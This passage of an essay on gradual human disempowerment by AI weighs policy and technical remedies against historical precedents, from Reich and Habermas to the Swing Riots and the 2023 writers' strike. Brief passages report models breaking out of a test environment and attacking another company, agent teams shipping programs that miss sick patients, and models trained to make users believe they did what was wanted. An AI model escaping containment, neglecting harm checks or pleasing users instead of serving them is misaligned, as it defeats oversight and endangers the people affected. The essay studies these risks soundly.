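Alaska is a milder real case. It repealed its income tax in 1980, after oil money arrived, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The cut became a major issue in the next election, and he withdrew from the race. Alaskans could therefore lose the money very easily, but their votes still counted and most of them had jobs.

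*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests avoiding the yearly dependence by using AI taxes to give everyone capital once, which they would have to invest and could spend only the returns from. In Merrow, at a 5% return, each adult would need 400,000 crowns of capital to receive 20,000 crowns a year. Providing that for every adult would take ten years of the government's entire revenue. Taking shares from companies would be quicker, but under a public fund like the one in Sanders's bill, the state would keep the shares.

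Kulveit replied that people would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights, which would make the state "a more load-bearing component". The critic asked why that would be worse than today, when the state already enforces those rights. Another reply on Kulveit's behalf was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it explains why ordinary dependence on the state could become dangerous.

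Critics of the welfare state had already made a large part of this argument. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), quoted Trotsky's warning that where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. The closest match is Charles Reich's law article *The New Property* (1964), which describes American government as a gigantic syphon that draws in revenue and pays it out as benefits, jobs, licences and contracts. Reich feared that people who lived on this money would lose their independence. In one case he discusses, the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to take Social Security pensions from people because they had once belonged to the Communist Party.

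Reich wanted government benefits to be as secure as property, and he wanted to stop governments from using them to "buy up" constitutional rights. He didn't want to abolish the welfare state, because he thought that would only hand power to giant private organisations. The Supreme Court made benefits somewhat more secure in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, when it decided that states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting them off (Resnik, 2020, *Constituting Security and Fairness*). A hearing can correct an official's mistake, but it can't stop a legislature from reducing everyone's benefit. *A New New Property*, a later article in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds that such procedural rights have done little for poor people, who have also suffered repeated cuts to antipoverty programmes.

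The idea that a repair in one system damages another is also old. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas argued that governments bring economic crises into politics when they manage them. They then need public loyalty, which they depend on culture to supply. He thought they could avoid a crisis of legitimacy in the long run only by changing the class structure or by escaping the need to justify themselves. Habermas covered the same three systems as Kulveit and colleagues, but the governments he described had to keep people motivated to work, study and take part in politics. Full substitution of AI for people would remove most of that need, making it much easier for a government to escape having to justify itself.

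### Whether people will act anyway

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that perhaps none of this needs special effort now. It argues that a sudden AI takeover has to be prevented in advance, but a gradual problem will become easier to understand as it develops. By then, it adds, people will have powerful AI to help them, and if everyone really is losing control, everyone will want to fix it. The post also argues that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies are unlikely to keep competing until they lose power when they could negotiate instead.

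According to the replies, people may see what is coming, but that is not enough to prevent it. A leader might knowingly agree to let AI take over after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then, and others would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Truthful advisers, whether human or AI, help only leaders who listen to them.

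History supports both sides. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. A few companies made most of those chemicals and could develop substitutes. Governments have known about climate change for longer and done less, because fossil fuels are much harder to give up. AI is like the ozone case in that few companies lead it, but like the climate case in that people would give up a lot by limiting it. Virginia's electricity tax suggests that legislators will act on a harm that voters can see on a bill, but a slow loss of bargaining power doesn't appear on any bill.

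The objection is therefore a good reason not to settle every detail of a tax now, but a weaker reason to delay protections, such as secure ownership of capital, that people can win only while they still have leverage.

### How much is new

| Proposal | Closest earlier version | What differs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | French data-protection law, 1978 | Protects collective influence, so individuals should not be free to waive it |
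| Limits on AI ownership | Statute of Mortmain, 1279 | Applies to an owner that could outcompete people |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Meade, 1964 | Taxes AI directly, with less confidence that redistribution is enough |
| Norms against autonomy | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Leaves the limit open |
| Stronger democracy | Dahl, 1989 | Asks for speed as well as better deliberation |

These proposals contain very little that is new about what to do or who should do it. They still rely mainly on legislatures and citizens, acting through laws, taxes and public deliberation. Token taxes are a new instrument, though other researchers supplied the detail. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful than Meade or Dahl about what such measures can achieve alone, and they have a more definite reason to act early, which is that people may lose the power to act later.

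Meade's and Reich's work already supports spreading the ownership of capital and protecting people's benefits from political pressure. The disempowerment argument is also a reason to do both before wages collapse, and to stop people from signing away human oversight. These two practical differences depend on AI replacing people completely or almost completely.

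## Technical proposals and whether they have older counterparts

Meade or Dahl could have proposed most of the laws and reforms that AI researchers recommend, but not anything that runs on a language model. If the AI research has reached new conclusions about what to do, they are most likely to be among its technical proposals. Kulveit and colleagues' paper sketches several of these in a line or two each. In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, posted a longer list of research projects on LessWrong, and Duvenaud described others that August in his 80,000 Hours interview.

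| Proposal | What it would do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI delegates | Bargain on behalf of one person | Researchers are testing agents that act for separate users |
| Understandability rules | Require AI output that people can follow unaided | Exist for some decisions, such as refusing credit |
| Joint tests | Score a person and an AI system working together | In use in research |
| Conditional prediction markets | Estimate what would follow from a decision | In use on a small scale |
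| Historical models | Check forecasting methods against the past | Several exist, and forecasting tests have begun |
| Simulated societies | Show how many agents behave together | In use in research |
| Ecosystem alignment | Keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving people | A name and a research question |

### Delegates that bargain for people

An AI delegate would represent one person's preferences in negotiations with companies, public offices and other people's delegates. Douglas links the idea to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would settle their conflicts efficiently.

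Suppose a data centre's fans keep forty households awake. Quiet is worth €500 a year to each household, or €20,000 in total, and quieter fans would cost the owner €12,000 a year. Even if the owner has a right to make noise, the households could pay for the new fans and still be better off. They probably won't, because they would have to find one another, agree on shares and deal with neighbours who hope somebody else will pay. AI delegates could do all of this for them overnight.

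Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive, so it makes sense to want it cheaper. But his argument is about efficiency and doesn't settle who pays. If the households have a right to quiet, the owner buys the fans. Otherwise the households need €12,000, which people who have lost their incomes can't raise, however well their delegates bargain.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he argues that most of the problem would go away if everyone had a capable and loyal AI representative early enough. This representative could invest a person's savings as competitively as anyone else's, and warn them when voters were about to lose control of a government. He wants a law requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models for particular users, much as some countries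 require telephone companies to open their lines to rivals.

Commenters on the post argued that while AI is fairly weak, its usefulness depends on the user's skill, so companies and governments with large legal departments gain the most. By the time AI is strong enough for skill not to matter, they argued, ordinary workers will have lost the jobs that gave them bargaining power. Duvenaud also expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves, because a citizen's AI that could organise an effective protest could also help organise a coup.

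Another commenter replied that "the powers that be" are not one group, and some would want to defend a system of delegates while others tried to corrupt it. That is a fair description of politics now, but divisions among the powerful don't give a redundant worker anything to trade. Delegates therefore look most useful to people who still have wages, savings or votes that count.

Giving each person a separate AI agent can also leave people worse off as a group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five AI models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted more than was available. The users were researchers sharing a computing budget, patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, programmers waiting to add code before a release, or people planning a group meal or trip. In each scenario, either one agent served all the users or each user had their own agent,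 with or without a way for the agents to message each other. The table gives the results for one model, Claude Opus 5.

| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Code queue: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |

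In the group bookings, the single agent honoured a user's specific request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't seen it before ordering. In the computing task, more agents did nothing when the groups were larger. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

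The remedies that worked resemble familiar committee practices. In the computing task, groups of four and eight outperformed the single agent when a leader was instructed to rank jobs by value. At the clinic, giving every agent three instructions about booking and following up raised the success rate from 71% to 95%. For the group bookings, the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed bookings with this block, 73% met the request, compared with 46% when they reran them without it.

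Separate delegates can therefore match one shared agent if they have common rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom similarly found that groups of farmers and fishers who managed a shared resource well usually had agreed rules and people who checked that others kept them. Paliskara and colleagues did not test Coase's kind of bargaining, in which one side pays the other to give way, and that might have worked better. Their other solution, a single agent for everyone, should worry anyone who fears disempowerment, because whoever controls that agent controls what everyone gets.

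### Keeping people able to understand and contribute

Kulveit and colleagues want to require AI output that people can understand well enough to deal with law, official procedures and science on their own. To test an AI-drafted tax rule, a regulator could ask accountants to apply it to ten cases without AI help. If they kept reaching different answers, the drafters would have to rewrite it.

Narrower requirements for clarity are decades old. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and Winner wanted designers to make systems that non-experts could understand. Engineers can now also train AI models directly for clarity. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check, and people also became better at checking them. But if an AI system designs a cheaper power grid through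 reasoning that nobody can follow, a country that insists on understanding the reasoning gives up the saving, while its rivals may accept the design.

Douglas also wants tests that score a person and a model together. He calls these centaur evaluations, after the chess term for a team of a human and a computer. Suppose a lawyer alone answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, a model alone answers 80%, and the two together answer 88%. A new model then scores 90% alone but explains its answers badly, so the lawyer sometimes overrules it when it is right, and together they score 89%. The new model is ten points better on an ordinary test but only one point better on the joint test, because the lawyer now lowers its score. A company that wanted to do well on the joint test would work on the model's explanations.

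Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments of roughly this kind in 2024. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pairs tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Joint work therefore seems likely to lose its advantage as models improve, unless someone deliberately builds models to be good partners. Douglas thinks many people would like such models, but that training a model to ask useful questions is harder than training it to make users think it did what they wanted. Testing with real users is also expensive.

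The idea of a partnership between people and computers is older than most of the technology. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to set the goals and computers to do the routine work. He expected machines to outdo people eventually, but thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500 before then.

### Whether complementary tools only delay replacement

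Much of the forum debate about Douglas's list was about whether that period is worth extending. One commenter said full automation would arrive soon anyway, so these tools would at best delay it a little. Greenblatt doubts they would delay it even that much, because businesses already have huge incentives to make people working with AI more productive. He thinks pushing harder might speed up AI development in general.

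Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come by default. He still thought the years in which a person with AI can outperform AI alone were crucial for getting useful things done, including work on this problem. He also suspected that companies pursue fully independent agents partly because they are an easy goal to define, so a good alternative might draw some investment away. He admitted that the alternative might instead increase demand for all kinds of AI.

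Another commenter argued that companies gain very little from automating 90% of a job, because the rare cases still need a person. If so, the reward for automating the last 10% is enormous, and a pleasant interface won't stop anyone from pursuing it. Under Greenblatt's post, someone who co-wrote The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays arguing that powerful people will stop investing in others once AI does their work, disagreed. He thought the share of the race to build such agents that came from culture and accident was closer to 50% than to 5%. Workshop Labs, a project Duvenaud mentions, is a bet on the same view. It wants people to build and own digital copies of their expertise.

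None of them offered data on what companies do with the money they earn from complementary tools, which would help settle the matter. Even if the sceptics are right that the tools only delay full substitution, Polanyi's defence of the Tudor laws against enclosure suggests that a delay can be worthwhile. People would have to use it to secure ownership of capital and legal protections, since full substitution would leave them no other work to find. They could easily waste the delay if a tool gave them five more years of good wages and left them feeling that all was well.

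### Prediction markets and models of the past

A conditional prediction market is meant to estimate the likely effects of a decision before anyone makes it. For example, a parliament might be considering a law that requires an official to approve every refusal of a benefit. Traders in two markets buy contracts that pay €1 if appeal judges overturn fewer than 10% of refusals in 2030. The first market counts only if the law passes and the second only if it fails, and the organisers refund everyone in the market that doesn't count. If the contracts trade at 62 cents in the first market and 38 cents in the second, the law appears to raise the chance of a good result by 24 percentage points.

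Market prices may imply that a law would improve results even when it has no effect. Suppose a healthy budget and a tight one are equally likely, and parliament passes the law 80% of the time under a healthy budget but 20% of the time under a tight one. Suppose also that the chance of few successful appeals is 70% with a healthy budget and 30% with a tight one, whether or not the law passes. If the law passes, the budget has an 80% chance of being healthy, so the chance of few successful appeals is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If it fails, the chance is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. Organisers could deal with this by deciding some cases at random, which is easier for small questions than for laws.

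Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people. The use of conditional markets to choose policies is a generation old: in 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and these markets would choose the policies. Metaculus, a forecasting site run by the disempowerment paper's co-author Deger Turan, already publishes conditional forecasts, without money at stake. If traders bet money, people who had lost their incomes would have little influence on prices, so their votes on goals would matter even more.

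It is less clear that historical models have an older counterpart. Forecasters could always compare old predictions with events, but they usually had to wait for the events to happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting and scoring predictions from 284 experts. Researchers can test a language model on past events immediately, but it may have seen the outcomes in training. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes this problem in financial forecasting, where researchers often tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Hindcast* (2026) reruns closed prediction markets and lets models search only material from before a chosen date. Searching improved forecasts when that material already discussed what later decided the event, but made them worse when it contained only speculation.

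Training a model from scratch on old text is a more thorough solution. Duvenaud planned a model of this kind, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) have now trained one, called talkie, on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they measure the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise is the improbability of the words in bits, so a description to which the model assigns half the probability scores one bit more. The scores rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

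That test measures how strange the future looks from 1930, and a model could do well on it without being able to predict the effects of any policy. Talkie's predictions have also been poor so far. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers treated a second world war as unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. Many intelligent people in 1930 would have agreed. Some modern material also got into the training text by accident, so the model can produce some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

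Other groups have built similar models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check for leaks, and *DatedGPT* (2026) is a set of small models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its own dated models as a cautious lower bound on how much anyone could have predicted. If the forecasts improve, a legislator could use them to judge which of two laws would better protect people's influence, and could check how often the same method had been right before.

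### Simulated societies and ecosystem alignment

Researchers can now run hundreds of AI agents together and watch how they trade, argue or copy one another. Douglas wants to know how ideas spread among such agents, and whether groups of them can escape a bad arrangement that no member can leave on its own. Duvenaud hopes small simulated villages and economies will show what keeps a political system stable, though he calls current ones ridiculously oversimplified.

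Social scientists have simulated societies for decades. In 1971 Thomas Schelling moved coins around a board to show that people with only mild preferences about their neighbours could end up sharply segregated. Schelling moved the coins by one rule, whereas a simulation that uses language models can include haggling, lying and changes of mind. The extra detail may make the simulation more lifelike, but it also makes the results harder to explain.

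AI agents may also resemble one another far more than people do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents at a time chose between two options. With one model, putting a different number in each agent's instructions raised the average number of completions from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Making identical agents act differently can evidently matter a good deal. People in a real village already differ from one another, so a simulation of nine copies may mostly show how identical agents behave.

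"Ecosystem alignment" is the most ambitious proposal and the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues use the term for the study of how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving human values, even when each system does what its owner asks. Douglas adds that influence runs in both directions, since a healthy democracy needs a constitution that serves its citizens and citizens who want that constitution. He wants what he calls a "friendly Leviathan", neither too strong nor absent, and a formal theory that could explain why the American constitution doesn't lead to the centralisation of power. He thinks the problem is so hard that people may have to wait for AI to solve it.

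Thomas Hobbes gave the Leviathan its name in 1651. James Madison offered an informal version of the theory in 1788, when he argued that each branch of government should have the means and the motive to resist the others. A mathematical theory that also covered AI systems would be new, but it has yet to be developed, so the only practical step it currently supports is more research.

### An old diagnosis applied to teams of AI agents

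In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person can assume that somebody else will act.

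In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in software. In one task, they asked agents for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so even a program that treated only the 27 needed to reach 95% and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

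The researchers compared a single agent doing a whole task with a team in which a manager divided the task among eight coders running on the same model. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of them will behave.

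In the transcripts, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix it once they had noticed. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. All the models came from one company, Anthropic.

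Srinivasan and colleagues then tried many remedies. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to think about safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped some models a little. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

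First-aid instructors have long told people to point at one bystander and ask that person to call an ambulance, so the principle isn't new. Applying it to AI teams is new, as is the ability to try a dozen arrangements hundreds of times and discover that several sensible ones fail. This is also a good example for the different-conclusions defence, because the researchers cite Darley and Latané, along with Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, and recommend something specific based on new evidence. Their findings would give an engineer who already knew the 1968 experiment a reason to organise a team of agents differently.

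### Whether better tools can change incentives

A safety lead protects whatever its owner has told it to protect. In a hospital that has decided to discharge patients it should treat, a well-organised team would carry out that decision more reliably. This is the standard sociological objection to technical fixes, that they improve how a system runs without changing who owns it or what it rewards. The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the phrase "technological fix" in 1966. He used it approvingly, because he thought a new device was often easier to supply than a change in behaviour. His critics have replied ever since that the device usually leaves the underlying problem in place.

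The experiments on shared resources illustrate their point. In one of the computing scenarios, four users had work that needed 288 million tokens and a budget of 100 million. The best possible coordination would have settled which third of the work to do first, but it couldn't have enlarged the budget or given the users a say in setting it. Delegates would likewise run on a company's computers, and that company could change its prices or terms.

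Douglas replies that AI could make new kinds of institution possible, such as mediators that can prove they are neutral, ways to disclose one fact without revealing others, and better methods of making decisions together. Incentives depend partly on what people can check. Two companies might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but carry on only because neither can verify the other's promise. A tool that proved compliance without exposing trade secrets would change their incentives. The Intelligence Curse adds that institutional remedies alone won't be stable, because the incentive to cut people out may already be affecting decisions while lawmakers are still negotiating.

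The history of nuclear test bans gives both sides some support. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, partly because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a bomb from an earthquake. Better seismology later made a complete ban much easier to check, and a treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force. Better seismology had removed one good reason to refuse a complete ban, but some governments had other reasons.

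Greenblatt's proposal for retraining rights accounts for this better than most of the listed proposals, because it pairs a technical tool with a law about what the owners of AI models must allow. It would also need a legislature willing to pass that law over the companies' objections, and voters who could still reward legislators for doing so.

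## Whether organised resistance can work when labour is not needed

Laws that cut into AI companies' profits usually need supporters who can make trouble for anyone blocking them. Marx assigned this role to organised workers, and unions played a large part in Polanyi's countermovement against the market. Kulveit and colleagues address most of their proposals to researchers and governments. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they have left out the people most likely to change the outcome. The objection to his view is that these people may soon lose their leverage if their labour is no longer needed.

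### Jedlička's critique

In August 2026 Jedlička criticised Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing a society that puts up little resistance as it slides towards catastrophe. His argument has five steps.

1. In the gradual scenarios, each change makes the next one worse, and nothing pushes back.
2. The public mostly looks on, without interpreting events or organising.
3. AI spreads in roughly the same way in every country.
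4. In reality, people have often organised against disruptive technologies, and countries with different institutions have adopted them differently.
5. So conflict is likely, and it could slow, stop or redirect AI.

Much depends on step 4. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might similarly organise while they still have them.

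This leads to Jedlička's main idea, the "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical point at which AI progress outruns human understanding and control. A social singularity happens when people's expectation of that event becomes strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. A few protests or a delayed law wouldn't count. The social singularity could come years before the technological one and might prevent it altogether, making the forecast self-defeating. Jedlička imagines societies splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

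He is right that AI development meets some resistance. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026, citing national security. OpenAI also paused its own testing that summer after two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. But the government later reversed its orders, and the public did not force anyone to stop in either case.

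Steps 2 and 3 are less fair to the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and argue that AI would help governments predict and suppress them. They also argue that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people have the least influence. Jedlička mentions their assumption about policing but doesn't argue against it.

If Jedlička is right, the different-conclusions defence has the two literatures the wrong way round, because the AI researchers lean towards determinism while Marx's ideas helped movements change the society he had described. This is a good point about who appears in the 2025 paper as an actor, but it doesn't show that the actors would win. Jedlička accepts that the outcome of a conflict is unpredictable and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power. Step 5 is therefore compatible with people fighting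 disempowerment and losing.

### Why people might lose their leverage

In March 1920 the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp and a brigade of soldiers seized Berlin. The army declined to defend the elected government, which fled. A general strike then left the capital without power or trams. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

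If AI systems had run the power stations, the ministries and the bank, Berlin would have carried on without the strikers. Kapp would have needed control of those systems, which might have been difficult to get, but he wouldn't have needed millions of people to cooperate.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of resistance. In 1990 millions of people in Britain refused to pay a new flat-rate local tax, and the government announced its abolition the next year. A government funded by AI profits would have little need for the money. Soldiers can desert or refuse to fire, and their officers know it, but a government with autonomous weapons needs far fewer soldiers.

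Revolt is a partial exception, because a crowd can do damage whether or not anybody needs its labour. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that peaceful ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because soldiers and police were more likely to change sides. Machines in their place wouldn't change sides out of sympathy, and automated surveillance could find the organisers before a crowd formed.

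If AI fully replaced human labour and policing were automated, the workers in Marx's programme and the unions in Polanyi's would lose the means they used to win their laws.

Peace researchers had already worked out part of the argument that people lose leverage when their labour is not needed. Writing about the Palestinians in 1989, Johan Galtung argued that refusing to cooperate has little force against an opponent who doesn't depend on the people refusing. He advised the Palestinians to work through other groups on whom the opponent does depend. If AI fully replaced human labour, very few such groups would remain, a possibility Galtung had no reason to consider.

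### The Luddites and the Swing Riots

The Luddites began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Unions were illegal, and strikes were hard to organise among people who worked in scattered villages, so the Luddites broke machines to force employers to bargain. Some employers raised wages for a while, but the machines still spread. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men the following January.

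Farm labourers in southern England did better in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, when they destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The state again punished them savagely, hanging 19 people and transporting about 500 to Australia. Jedlička says the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. They judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century.

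The labourers succeeded partly because the machines weren't worth much to farmers. Labour was cheap, and men without winter work claimed poor relief, which farmers helped to pay for through local taxes. Some farmers seem to have welcomed an excuse to get rid of the machines. An employer who saved as little from AI as a Kent farmer did from a threshing machine might well give it up too, but full substitution implies much larger savings.

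The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that the riots also increased support for parliamentary reform in nearby constituencies at the 1831 election, which led to the Reform Act of 1832. Rioters without a vote had helped to bring about the reform, but other people got most of the benefit. The Act gave the vote to many middle-class men but not to farm labourers, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

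Neither group relied mainly on withholding its labour, so automated policing would have hurt them more than automated work. Governments could automate policing well before employers automate work.

### Workers whom employers still need

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI. The studios thought it was too early to negotiate about AI and preferred to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). Getting an agreement took a strike of 148 days, by the WGA's count (2023).

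Under that agreement, as the WGA summarises it, AI-generated material can't reduce a writer's credit. A studio can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if it gives them AI-generated material. The union also reserved the right to argue that training AI on writers' work is illegal, but the deal didn't stop studios from training on scripts they owned. Of the members who voted, 99% approved the deal.

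The union next negotiated in spring 2026, when the industry was shrinking. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) reports that the union's health plan had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because of the strike. This time the union settled within weeks, without striking. One of its leaders told the Los Angeles Times, in *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026), that members' first reaction was relief. The new contract keeps the 2023 rules on AI and also requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, according to the WGA's guide to the contract.

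If the writers had agreed to wait until 2026, they would have been seeking their first AI rules when they were least able to sustain a strike. This is good evidence for acting early, but the industry's troubles had causes other than AI, so they don't show that AI had already weakened the union. The agreement also binds only the companies it covers, so if AI could fully replace writers, a new company could make programmes without them and ignore the agreement.

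Until then, automation may strengthen the workers who remain. In a hypothetical port, 40 technicians paid €300 a day each do work that once needed 2,000 dockers. Doubling their pay would cost the owner another €12,000 a day, while a strike that closed the port would cost €2 million. The economist Alfred Marshall observed in 1890 that workers can push up their wages most easily when they are essential and account for little of the total cost.

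But the technicians might use their power only for themselves. The more they charge, the more the owner gains by automating their jobs too. Workers can also overestimate how essential they are. In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept much of the traffic moving.

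The key workers for AI are the people who build it. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on collective action inside AI laboratories, but there are some examples. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and the company did not renew it. Google also promised after the protest not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. OpenAI's employees showed that they had a great deal of power when the board dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days.

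In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They asked for the option of slowing down but did not threaten to stop work. They also wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, these employees could be among the first to lose their leverage, although Jedlička would expect many of them to be loyalists anyway.

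### Votes and courts without labour power

*The Digital Gorilla* lists the checks people have on the state: voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone despite the law. People can use all of these without a job. *How to Count AIs* also holds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections might continue but matter less and less as politicians rely on AI to write, interpret and carry out the law.

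Pensioners are an encouraging case because they can't strike, yet politicians in most rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. But workers pay the taxes that fund pensions, and they expect to retire one day themselves. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its voters when nearly all of them are in the position of pensioners.

Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969, when it was already a well-established democracy, and it has remained one. Institutions already in place before easy money arrives can evidently survive it. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so their experience supports building protections early but can't show whether those protections would last if labour were fully replaced.

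Voters seem to want a say before they lose their jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, cites evidence that citizens have views on the pace and terms of technological change as well as on compensation for those who lose out. Far fewer people have protested in the streets. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) counted dozens of protesters when Stop the AI Race marched on three AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026.

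A court case needs even fewer people. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including computer systems (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

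Even if the nonprofits won completely, they would need the state to enforce the result. The founder of one of them said that a pause would require government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. In September, Florida had made the narrower request that a judge bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reports in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida's lawsuit may not have been the reason, since OpenAI had also had its security scare that summer.

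Courts can also work against restraint. In September 2026 four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. But because of competition, slowing down alone is the option companies are least likely to choose.

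An early win may not last, either. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that institutions often respond to challenges by denying harm, obscuring who is responsible and resisting audits. It advises campaigners to keep up the pressure well after a first victory, but that is harder for people who can no longer strike.

### What full substitution changes

| Means of resistance | What it relies on | Under full substitution |
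|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers who need workers | No force |
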